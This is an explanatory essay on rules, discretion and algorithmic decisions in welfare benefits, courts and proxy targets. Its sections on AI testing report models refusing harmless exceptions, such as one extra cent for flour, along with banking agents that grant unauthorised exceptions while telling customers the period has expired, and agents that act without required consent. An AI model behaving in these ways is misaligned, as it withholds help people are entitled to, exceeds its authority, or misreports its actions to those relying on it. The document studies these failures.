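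Counsel for the social development department and the agency said about 15 million people were on the system, and replacing automation with human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis". He conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. But in the High Court, the government had accepted that the appeal process was too narrow, because the regulations barred any evidence the applicant had not supplied at the start. An applicant who learned only from the refusal that the funeral money was a problem could not then submit evidence to explain it.

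The judges asked why people who could not use the online system could not get help at the agency's offices. The Treasury's counsel pointed to self-help kiosks, email assistance and outreach programmes. The court reserved judgment. It had still not ruled on 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government was holding back its plan for a permanent income support policy until the court ruled.

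The estimate of 139 billion rand depends on how far the government would have to raise the grant and the income threshold, so it doesn't measure the cost of weighing individual circumstances. A more relevant figure is the government's claim in the High Court that leaving out loans and gifts would cost up to 60 billion rand. Twala reports this once as an increase *of* 60 billion and once as an increase *to* 60 billion. At 4,440 rand per person a year, 60 billion would pay about 13.5 million people, so the second version implies roughly five million more recipients than now.

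That is a great deal of money for a government already borrowing heavily, and the Treasury is right that the government would have to fund it somehow. But the money would go to people who meet the conditions as the judge read them. If a government can afford to pay only eight million people, it could set a lower threshold, which voters and courts can see, instead of counting funeral collections as income.

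### The cost of asking

Hearing people out also takes staff. If an official spent five minutes every month on each of the 15 million people on the South African system, the work would take 1.25 million hours a month. At 150 working hours a month each, that would require more than 8,300 officials who do nothing else, and "administrative paralysis" would fairly describe the first few months.

But nobody needs to review the claims that the software approves. It does not pay roughly 6.5 million people. If 5% of them complained that it had misread a deposit, and an official spent 20 minutes on each complaint, about 720 officials could do the work. If half complained, it would take about 7,200. These percentages are invented, but the range shows that the number of officials needed depends mostly on how often the rule goes wrong and how many people object. An agency can reduce that number by first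 fixing the common errors in the rule, for example by ignoring transfers between members of one household, and keeping its officials for the unusual cases.

### Who would get the exceptions

Some people explain themselves better than others. If an agency makes exceptions only for those who ask, the cleaner's chances may depend on whether she knows that one-off payments matter and can get a letter from her former employer. But Garcia-Gomez found that discretion helped lower-wage applicants for disability insurance on average. Still, the people with the most unusual circumstances may also be the least able to describe them. The South African campaigners say about 14% of eligible people lack internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). An online form for explaining deposits would be useless to them.

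Cen and Raghavan partly meet this objection by requiring the decision-maker to justify the system before using it. Their procedure for challenging a decision afterwards is less help to the poor, because few people living on 624 rand a month could use it without a lawyer. The procedure is modelled on American employment discrimination law. The claimant must first show that the agency neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The agency can then reply that doing better would have taken significant resources, and the claimant must propose a workable alternative.

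When a deposit pushes someone over the threshold, it would be better for the agency to ask her, by phone or at an office, what the money was for before refusing her claim. Articulate claimants would still have an advantage, but people would no longer need to know in advance which fact could save their claim.

### Exceptions that swallow the rule

The Treasury's deeper worry is that any claimant could call any deposit a gift. If officials believe everyone, the threshold no longer excludes anyone, and if they believe only some claimants, similar cases get different decisions.

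Under Aristotle's test, a reason justifies an exception only if the lawmaker would have accepted it for everyone in the same position. If holiday pay from a former job justifies paying the cleaner, it justifies paying every claimant who received the same kind of pay. An agency that records its reasons for exceptions can see when one recurs and ask for the rule to be amended to include it. It can also require more evidence when larger amounts are at stake. Even with these safeguards, officials may still make more mistakes than the rule would produce, and Schauer's argument for forbidding exceptions holds wherever they would.

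Forbidding exceptions does not always prevent them, though. In the 1970s many American states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes. As Cen and Raghavan recount, many juries refused to convict murderers rather than send them to an automatic death. Their not guilty verdicts were exceptions made without giving reasons that anyone could review. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held, in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, that a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence. Mandatory minimum sentences also shifted power to prosecutors, who could use a charge that carried a heavy sentence to obtain a guilty plea.

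## The case for letting AI do the weighing, and how AI systems have done in tests

An official can hear the cleaner out, but hiring enough officials is expensive, and two officials may still give her different answers. Supporters of machine judgement think software could study every claim as closely as a conscientious official would, for a few cents, and give the same answer whenever the facts are the same.

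### A specific instruction for each person

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made an ambitious version of this claim several years before chatbots could read case files. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, summarises their argument as being that the distinction between rules and standards will disappear once algorithms can take every circumstance into account.

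Under Casey and Niblett's scheme, the legislature would set a goal, such as fewer deaths without needless delay. A predictive model would estimate how dangerous each speed is for a particular driver, car, road and weather. The system would then turn the estimate into an order, such as 38 miles an hour for the next two miles. The driver would get this order instead of a rule, such as "do not exceed 25 miles an hour", or a standard, such as "do not drive too fast in bad weather".

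A personal instruction would fit the case as closely as a standard does, and people would know it before they act, as they do with a rule. The cleaner could learn in February that her holiday pay would not affect her benefit, so she would not need to ask her former employer to split it.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly predicts that "computable standards and dynamic rules" will be this age's contribution to the form of law. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) regards Aidid and Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) as the most developed plan for such institutions, but denies that they would amount to a perfected legal order.

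The scheme needs an objective precise enough for a model to work with. "Fewer deaths without needless delay" doesn't specify how many minutes of delay are acceptable to prevent one death, and the model cannot choose a speed until someone decides. It also becomes hard to see whether drivers are treated equally. If the system uses 200 facts about each driver, hardly any two drivers will share all of them. No road sign shows the limit that applied to someone fined for doing 41, and her neighbour's limit may have been 44. Rane adds that machine learning researchers have many reasons to doubt the prediction and to be wary of letting algorithms determine guilt.

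### Language models that read the whole file

A language model does not need a numerical objective. An agency can give it the words "in reasonable need", the policy handbook and the cleaner's file, and ask for a decision with reasons. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law review article that opposes using models in this way, reports that supporters promise better interpretation than biased humans can offer, and far more of it, because models are cheap to run at scale.

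AI could make a standard much less expensive to apply. In the earlier example, a rule cost 400,000 euros to draft, while a standard cost 50,000 euros to draft and 75 euros per claim for an official to apply. Suppose software can apply either one for 10 cents per claim. With 100,000 claims, the standard would cost 60,000 euros in its first year and the rule 410,000. But if officials check one in twenty of the software's decisions under the standard, at 75 euros each, that adds 375,000 euros a year. The saving therefore depends mostly on how many of the software's decisions officials need to check.

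*Generative Misinterpretation* objects that any person or computer can put words on a page, so fluent text alone does not make a model's output a legitimate act of interpretation. The article finds no convincing account of what would. This objection is strongest for courts, whose written reasons become part of the law. It is weaker for a benefits office, which already sends out thousands of standard letters that set no precedent. Even so, a claimant needs the reasons in her letter to be the ones that decided her case.

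Agencies have started with more modest uses. According to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which tests how well models explain refusals, benefit agencies use language models to turn the policies of US food and health programmes into code. The code is accurate but incomplete. Caseworkers also follow chatbots' answers to questions about food benefits. Both uses already influence who gets help, although the models do not decide claims.

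To weigh the cleaner's circumstances, a model must at least be able to tell a rule's wording from its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a test that psychologists have used on people. A household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, while someone with bare, filthy feet breaks the purpose but not the wording. People weigh both when judging whether a visitor broke the rule. Earlier research had found that models' answers to such questions correlated very highly with people's.

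Developers also ask their models not to take instructions too literally. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, told them to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules don't cover every situation, but it keeps firm rules where errors would be severe or the model's judgement may not be reliable enough. It also tells Claude to follow a restrictive instruction from a business if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one, and an income limit nearly always has such a reason.

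### A family one dollar over the limit

In the first tests of models on exceptions, the models had to predict people's judgements. MoralExceptQA, a set of cases published in 2022, covered acts such as cutting in line and interfering with someone's property. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models predicted these judgements better when a prompt led them through the reasoning in steps. But *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) recounts that the models still did little better than chance, and often predicted either that people would always allow the rule to be broken or that they never would.

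DiSorbo and colleagues asked models to make the decision themselves. They wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it, and varied each request six ways, from a small breach to a large one. In one, a welfare counsellor may give food stamps today to families with a gross monthly income of 150 dollars or less, while other families may have to wait up to 45 days. The six families earn 151, 176, 201, 226, 251 and 400 dollars. The other scenarios include a shop that only takes back shirts in their original condition, a bank with a minimum credit score, a pizza chain with a ten-mile delivery limit, and a friend who wants flour for a birthday cake but will not pay more than 10 dollars.

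The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered all ten scenarios, with one of the six versions chosen at random each time, so about 50 people judged each version. They answered yes or no and then explained why. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic answered the same questions, between five and 1,000 times each. For each version the researchers calculated:

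**refusal rate = number of "no" answers / (number of "yes" answers + number of "no" answers)**

They discarded any model response that did not begin with yes or no, but 99.6% of responses in the main test did.

For the family at 151 dollars, 79.1% of people handed over the food stamps at once. With about 50 people per version, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. When the cheapest flour cost 10.01 dollars, 92.3% bought it. When a shirt had arrived torn, 72.7% took it back.

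The models nearly always refused. People were significantly more lenient than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. People also cared how far a request departed from the policy. Most (59.6%) would deliver a pizza to someone a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery limit, but 90.6% refused a customer 15 miles outside it. The size of the breach made little difference to most of the models' answers.

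This is good evidence that the models were stricter than the public. It is harder to say whether they were too strict, especially about the food stamps. The scenario does not specify whether the counsellor has the power to make an exception. If she does not, the 79.1% were giving away public money without authority. The question also allows only a yes or a no, so she cannot refer the family to a supervisor or ask whether next month's income will be lower. A human counsellor would probably do one of these before refusing.

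The flour case is much clearer, because spending one more cent on a friend's cake requires no legal authority and the friend would presumably rather have the cake. Refusing to spend the extra cent misses the purpose of the instruction.

### Attempts to make the models more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues first tried telling models to use an ethical theory: consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, deontology, which judges it by duties, or virtue ethics, which judges it by the character of the person acting. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour under all three. Its consequentialist reason was that the friend might be upset about the extra cent, its deontological reason was that it had a duty to follow the instruction, and its virtue ethics reason was that respecting the limit showed trustworthiness. An agency could read any of these answers and think the model had weighed the matter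 carefully.

Making a model reason in explicit steps helped a little. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, it reduced the gap between the model's and people's refusal rates, averaged across the versions, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering without being told to, also rarely made exceptions.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, had a much larger effect. The researchers trained some models on only the participants' yes-or-no answers and others on both the answers and the explanations.

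| Average gap from people, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained with explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o needed only 50 answers with explanations per scenario, compared with 303 without them. Explanations were critical, according to the paper's abstract, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better without them. OpenAI's platform also rejected the training data for several scenarios, including the one about food stamps, which Gemini did train on. GPT-4o's 15.9 points therefore come from five scenarios about a shirt, an essay deadline, an airline ticket, an executive's phone calls and the flour.

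The last row is the most promising for public agencies, because nobody will have trained the model on unusual claims. A model trained on a scenario about flour became more flexible in one about pizza. To check whether the models had merely learned to say yes more often, the researchers shuffled the six versions of each scenario into every possible order and compared the models' refusal rates with people's each time. The true order fitted far better than the shuffled ones, so the models had learned something about which breaches people mind most.

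The gap is a strange target for an agency, though. A model that always delivered the pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the limit would agree with the majority but still score a gap of 40.4 points, because 40.4% of people refused. To score zero, it would have to refuse 40.4% of identical customers. This hardly matters for pizza, but a benefits agency that matched the public in this way would be deciding at random which families with the same income to help.

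Part of the improvement may come from this kind of variation. The researchers ran most of the original models at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness, but ran the fine-tuned models at the normal setting. When they repeated the test with fine-tuned models at zero, each model almost always gave the same answer each time it saw a given version. These models were still far more lenient than the originals, with average refusal rates of 54.2% for OpenAI's and 61.7% for Google's after training on yes or no answers. The training therefore changed the decisions as well as adding randomness to them.

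### AI judges and the letter of the law

Lawyers have run similar experiments with professional judges instead of the public. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges responded much more to sympathy than to precedent, while law students in the earlier research had decided much as GPT-4o did.

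Changing the instructions made little difference. Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by Claude at their request and lightly edited by them, the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Participants, acting as judges in Wyoming or South Dakota, decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim about a car accident. Some had to apply a rule and others a standard. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. By that account, AI models applied the law with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges reached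 inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

That is an impressive result on one technical question. Most benefit claims are technical too, and an agency would value software that never misapplies a complicated test. But Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, and they acknowledge that a standard may give a judge discretion to depart from its obvious reading. A perfect score does not show how the model would handle a fact the legal test omits, such as the cleaner's holiday pay.

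Posner suspects that the models' strictness is a weakness. He points out that law students are also strict, and asks whether anyone would want them to be judges. The argument is that experienced judges depart from the law more than students do and are better at judging, so departing from the law is part of judging well.

This does not follow, because experienced judges could be better than students for other reasons and still be wrong to favour likeable defendants. The war crimes experiment tested only whether sympathy changes decisions. Sympathy is a poor reason for an exception and would fail Aristotle's test, because no legislature is likely to have wanted lighter treatment for likeable war criminals. The cleaner's claim rests on a fact about her income and would be just as good if she were rude. Sympathy did not change GPT-4o's decisions, which counts in its favour if it would still take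 the holiday pay into account, but the experiment did not test that.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to the cleaner's case. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. In each experiment, the legal rule could conflict with justice in the particular case. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking them to give reasons changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but stayed far more rigid than people.

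These results count against the claim that models can do the weighing. Schauer's rule-sensitive particularism requires weighing the rule and the case together. A model that goes from one extreme to the other when its instruction changes would in effect leave the decision to whoever wrote the instruction. It would refuse the cleaner under the first instruction, and under the second it might pay both her and the man on a steady 1,050 euros, whom the legislature meant to exclude.

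### Wording, leniency and newer models

The models in these exception tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Later studies do not repeat the food stamps scenario, but they suggest that strictness is only part of the problem. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 19 of 22 models tended to keep to the rule in a set of plain dilemmas, and that newer releases from most developers did so more firmly than older ones. When the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, most of the models shifted towards breaking the rule.

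A newer model could therefore refuse a claimant who states her income in two lines and make an exception for one who writes movingly about her children. If both have the same income for the same reasons, this is the favouritism that supporters of fixed rules fear. This need not conflict with GPT-4o's indifference to the war crimes defendant, because the simulated appeal included law and precedent to follow and the dilemmas did not. Agencies would need to test their own instructions, because results from one setting may not carry over to another.

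An AI system's judgement can also change with the wording of the policy it applies. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example in which a DeepSeek model had to say whether another AI system had broken a safety policy by republishing public health material. It found no breach in any of three runs, and none when the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice. After two other rewrites that also kept the meaning the same, it judged the same act to be a breach, calling it unauthorised use of copyrighted content. This single example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

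*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models on 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, presenting each rule in the prompt either alone or with all the others. The models found a rule broken less often when they could see the full set. That may sometimes be right, since one rule can qualify another. But an agency that pastes in a single paragraph on income could refuse more people than one that pastes in the whole handbook, even if nobody chose a stricter policy.

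Past decisions can also influence a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), researchers showed models a few earlier cases with their recorded outcomes before asking about a new request. The recorded outcomes shifted one model's decisions by 27 points on the 45 requests it had decided the same way all six times without them, and by 45 points on the other 20. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found that precedents had little effect. An agency that gives a model its old files to make decisions more consistent may succeed, but it may also repeat its old mistakes.

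These effects can produce both bias and noise. If a model uses the same instructions for every claimant, a quirk in the wording biases all the decisions in the same direction, and this bias does not average out as the differences between officials partly do. Claimants' letters also differ in style, so a model that responds to style brings back some noise.

Models that act as well as judge can also be too lenient without anyone intending it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, on long assignments as patients' advocates. The agents read the guidance on when they needed consent in 76% of runs, but agents that had read it still often acted without consent. Of the combinations of model and assignment where a permission failure occurred, 68% had the failure in at least two runs, so running a model again will often produce the same failure.

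*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) used two separate language models to compare what banking agents did with what they told customers in 3,120 simulated conversations. In the typical mismatch, a customer asked for a credit withdrawal after the permitted period and the agent carried it out. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired. Someone reading only the messages would think the agent was too strict, but the account shows that it made an exception nobody had authorised. The study also found that a model's compliance depends partly on the software around it, so an agency has to test the whole system.

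It may be safer to use a model to find unusual cases than to decide them. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tested a model on 11 loan files containing 13 known departures from a bank's policy, and the model correctly marked 11 of the departures. It recognised one of the other two but let it pass because the application already mentioned it. The model also found departures that staff had overlooked, and raised some false alarms. Eleven files are very few, but a false alarm takes up only some of an official's time, whereas a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reaches a similar position on child welfare and recommends using models to draw out relevant information, with human discretion at the centre.

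### Whose answers should a model match?

Whether a model is too strict depends on whom the researchers compare it with. DiSorbo and colleagues used members of the public and accept that professionals might follow policy more closely. Unlike a welfare counsellor, their participants were free to be generous, because they had no budget to keep to, no auditor to satisfy, and no family at 152 dollars next in the queue.

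The public's answers were also inconsistent. People refused the family with 201 dollars more often than the family with 226. Different people judged the two families, so the difference is probably due to chance, but a model trained to copy the answers could learn it as policy. The 79.1% who helped the family at 151 dollars are better evidence about the rule. Their answers suggest that people dislike a limit at which one dollar can mean a 45-day wait. A legislature could respond by reducing help gradually as income rises.

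Models can imitate lay opinion quite well in some areas. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models tracked what people considered reasonable fairly well across 25 questions, though their answers varied far less than people's. One exception was a question about detaining immigrants, where the model's answer was higher than the human's in about 94% of pairings. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), however, models' answers about the meaning of legal texts were at best moderately correlated with people's.

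A model that imitates human judgement well can still depart from the law. Arbel (2026), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published studies with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions and found that models reproduced ways in which lay judgement departs from legal doctrine. In judging carelessness, for example, the models gave more weight to what other people usually do than to costs and benefits. Rane points out that the law's "reasonable person" is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. An official likewise has to decide by the purpose of the programme, even if most people would decide differently on the spot.

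Professional judgement is a better yardstick for applying the law, but it can be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences models gave with the average sentence judges gave. Every model was closer to that average than the judges themselves were, which the study suggests means that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately.

The conclusion depends on an assumption about what the right sentence is. Suppose the judges' sentences average 30 months with a standard deviation of 12, and a model always outputs 38. The model is only 8 months from the average, closer than a typical judge. If the right sentence is 30 months, the model's mean squared error is 64 and the judges' is 144, so the model is better. But if the judges are too harsh and the right sentence is 20 months, the model's error is 18² = 324 and the judges' is 10² + 12²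 = 244. The model is then worse than the judges, although it is still 8 months from their average.

Examinations avoid some of this difficulty because experts can mark the reasoning as well as the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners worried that the models' fluent writing could persuade inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed arguments. When another language model marked the papers, its grades differed substantially from the examiners', so an agency should not rely on a second model to check the first.

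An agency could test whether a model can handle the cleaner's claim by giving it pairs of files. In one pair, the extra 120 euros would be holiday pay from an old job in the first file and a permanent rise in the second, and the decisions should differ. In another, both claimants would have the same holiday pay but one would write a much more moving letter, and the decisions should be the same. The agency could then reword its instructions and run every pair again. Someone with authority over the benefit would first have to decide whether holiday pay counts.

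## Whether a fixed target can stand for a programme's purpose

Whether holiday pay counts as income is a single question. An agency that replaces its 1,000-euro limit with a predictive model has to answer many more, because the model needs a target, which is a measurable quantity to estimate for each applicant. In the housing benefit model described at the start, the target was missed rent, and the agency paid everyone whose chance of falling behind within six months was 30% or more. Under the law, the benefit is for people who cannot afford somewhere to live. Somebody had to choose missed rent, six months and 30%, because the law does not mention them.

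### From the law to the code

Someone first has to choose which outcome the benefit should change. Some tenants keep up with the rent by skipping meals, so an agency that wants to prevent evictions will pay different people from one that wants to prevent hardship.

Suppose the agency settles on preventing evictions. It still has to decide whether to help the people at greatest risk or the people it can help most. One family's debts are so large that the benefit would only cut its chance of eviction from 90% to 85%. For another family, the benefit would cut the chance from 50% to 10%. A model that ranks families by risk puts the first family higher, although paying families like the second would prevent eight times as many evictions. Whoever chooses what the model predicts is making a moral decision about whether the state should give up on the first family.

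Evictions are rare and slow, but landlords record missed rent every month, so the agency predicts missed rent as a proxy for eviction. The model will then learn to rate tenants who skip meals to pay on time as low risk.

This kind of substitution seems to be common. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they turn a vague goal into a target. They made do with the data at hand and tried to satisfy five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. When a target failed on one criterion, such as predictability, they might swap it for another. In the housing agency, a data scientist who found evictions too hard to predict could switch to missed rent, which the law does not mention, and report a much more accurate model.

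A sensible target can still fail because of the choice of data. The agency's old files mostly describe people who received the benefit, which helped them pay their rent. Suppose 40% of cleaners with one child would miss rent without the benefit, but only 15% miss it when they receive the benefit. If the agency paid nearly all of them, its files show a rate of about 15%. A model trained on those files puts such cleaners well below the 30% cut-off, so the agency stops paying people the benefit was helping.

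The agency should have predicted what would happen if it did nothing. Statisticians write this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome *Y* without the intervention for someone with the recorded characteristics *X*. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests whether language models deal with this problem in child welfare, health care and employment services. In the child welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to pass on a report about a child for investigation. The right target is the risk of another report if they don't pass it on. But when they did pass a report on, the records show only what happened after an investigation and perhaps some help. The test uses synthetic records modelled on the screening system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The question is relevant to benefit agencies because they already use language models to turn policy into code.

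The agency must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and its cut-off implies an answer. By the formula given earlier for refusing a claim, an agency that refuses everyone below 30% treats one wrong refusal as 2.3 times as harmful as one wrong payment (0.7 divided by 0.3), though perhaps nobody there chose that ratio. If a recession brings in more applicants and the agency raises the cut-off to 45% to stay within its budget, the ratio falls to 1.2. The agency then gives a family in need about half as much weight, relative to wasted money, as it did before, although nobody has decided that it should.

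Finally, someone has to set a date for reviewing the target, because rents rise, landlords change how they collect them, and a model trained in 2024 could still be deciding claims in 2030. The agency should also decide in advance what happens if that date passes without a review. Stopping the model may delay payments, but if it keeps running, applicants bear the risk that its target is out of date.

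An income limit involves many of the same choices, since low monthly income is also only a proxy for need. But the cleaner can read the limit in the law the legislature passed, while she may never learn that the agency is trying to predict missed rent.

### What goes wrong when nobody cheats

If the cleaner has her holiday pay split to stay under the limit, she is deliberately responding to the rule. But Goodhart's law also covers measures that mislead an agency when nobody is trying to influence them, as happens in a very simple model.

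Let *T* be an applicant's true need and *P* the score that the agency measures. The score differs from the need by an error, *E*:

**P = T + E**

Assume that *T* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero, so a score of 20 means 20 points above average. The expected need of someone whose score is *p* is then:

**expected T, given P = p: p × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))**

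When the two variances are equal, need and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given total. In general, the best straight-line prediction of *T* from *P* has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of *P*. The covariance is var(*T*), because the error is unrelated to need, and the variance of *P* is var(*T*) + var(*E*). For normal variables, the expected need lies exactly on that line.

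Suppose need and the error in measuring it both have a standard deviation of 10 points. People who score 20 points above average are then only about 10 points needier than average. If an agency switches from choosing applicants at random to choosing people with that score, it will record an improvement of 20 points, but the real improvement will be 10. If the error had a standard deviation of 20 points, the real improvement would be 4.

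The agency has still chosen sensibly, because people with higher scores are needier on average and it has no other information. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in designing AI systems, compares this with picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome. The agency only has to discount each score by the right fraction, but to find that fraction it must learn the true need of at least some applicants, for instance by visiting a few hundred of them.

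Errors do more damage when a few of them are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats a measure as the sum of a goal and an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the very highest scores can indicate less of what the agency wants than lower scores do. Suppose the housing agency ranks applicants by the rent debt recorded in their files. Fifty applicants really owe 6,000 euros, and in 100 other files a clerk has typed 600 as 6,000. Those 150 people owe 2,400 euros on average, which is less than the debt of an applicant ranked below them whose file correctly shows 3,000.

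People game a measurement when they change it because they know how the agency uses it. For example, a landlord might advise a tenant to hold back a month's rent before applying. The measurement error then depends on the decision, and it is largest for people who understand the system and have the most to gain. If the agency responds by discounting everyone's score, it penalises honest applicants for what others did.

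An agency can also distort its own measure. If it starts paying the benefit straight to landlords, missed rent will fall even in households that still cannot buy food. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this kind of failure as causal, meaning that the measure and the goal are correlated but acting on one may not affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. If informative answers tend to be longer, the program that scores them may learn to reward length, and the chatbot will produce longer answers that are no better.

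A target can also fail because the purpose itself changes. Suppose parliament extends the housing benefit to people leaving violent partners. Missed rent may be as good a sign of rent trouble as before, with nobody gaming it. But many of the people parliament now wants to help have never had a tenancy in their own name, so more accurate records of missed rent would not help them. Someone has to notice that the law has changed and replace the target.

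### Medical costs as a measure of health

The simple model assumes that the error has nothing to do with who the person is. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly that assumption can fail in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its target was their medical costs in the following year.

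Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the program's inputs and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the extra care. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study suggests several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. The program correctly predicted these lower costs, and so gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients. In the simple model, this means the error for Black patients averaged well below zero, and collecting more of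 the same data would not have removed it.

To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase would probably be smaller in a real program, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year the program was meant to predict.

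The researchers also trained new models with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, so an agency that checked only overall accuracy might have approved either.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it experimented with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

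The number of chronic conditions is a better target, but it is still a proxy, because someone who seldom sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record and may look healthier than they are. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests are less affected by this problem, although a patient still has to turn up for them. These measures also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

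Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target because the care programme aims partly to save money. But an agency with that aim should care most about costs that extra care can prevent, such as emergency visits and hospital stays. In the model that predicted only those costs, 21% of the highest-risk group were Black. Total cost was therefore a poor target for saving money as well as for finding the sickest patients.

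### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of covid. On 31 March, the education secretary directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) lists five aims for the replacement system, the first of which is to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. A stable distribution cannot stand for that aim, because handing out the usual number of each grade by lottery would also have kept the distribution stable.

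Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. At A level, the exams English students usually take at 18, the teachers' estimates would have increased the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Research suggested that teachers were better at ranking students than at predicting their results, so for most students Ofqual's model used the teacher's ranking but not the estimated grade. The model used each school's past results, adjusted for how well the students being graded had done in earlier exams, to predict how many of each grade the school would get, then assigned those grades in rank order.

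If the model predicted three As for a chemistry class of 30, the student ranked fourth got a B. She might have worked hard enough that year to earn an A, but neither her work nor her teacher's grade could add a fourth. Cen and Raghavan's point about uncertainty applies to her because no data available in August 2020 could show how she would have done in an exam she never sat.

Statistics work especially badly for small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, taking past years into account. Because the teachers' grades were usually generous, this helped students in less common subjects. The share of A* grades in Latin was 19.2 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics.

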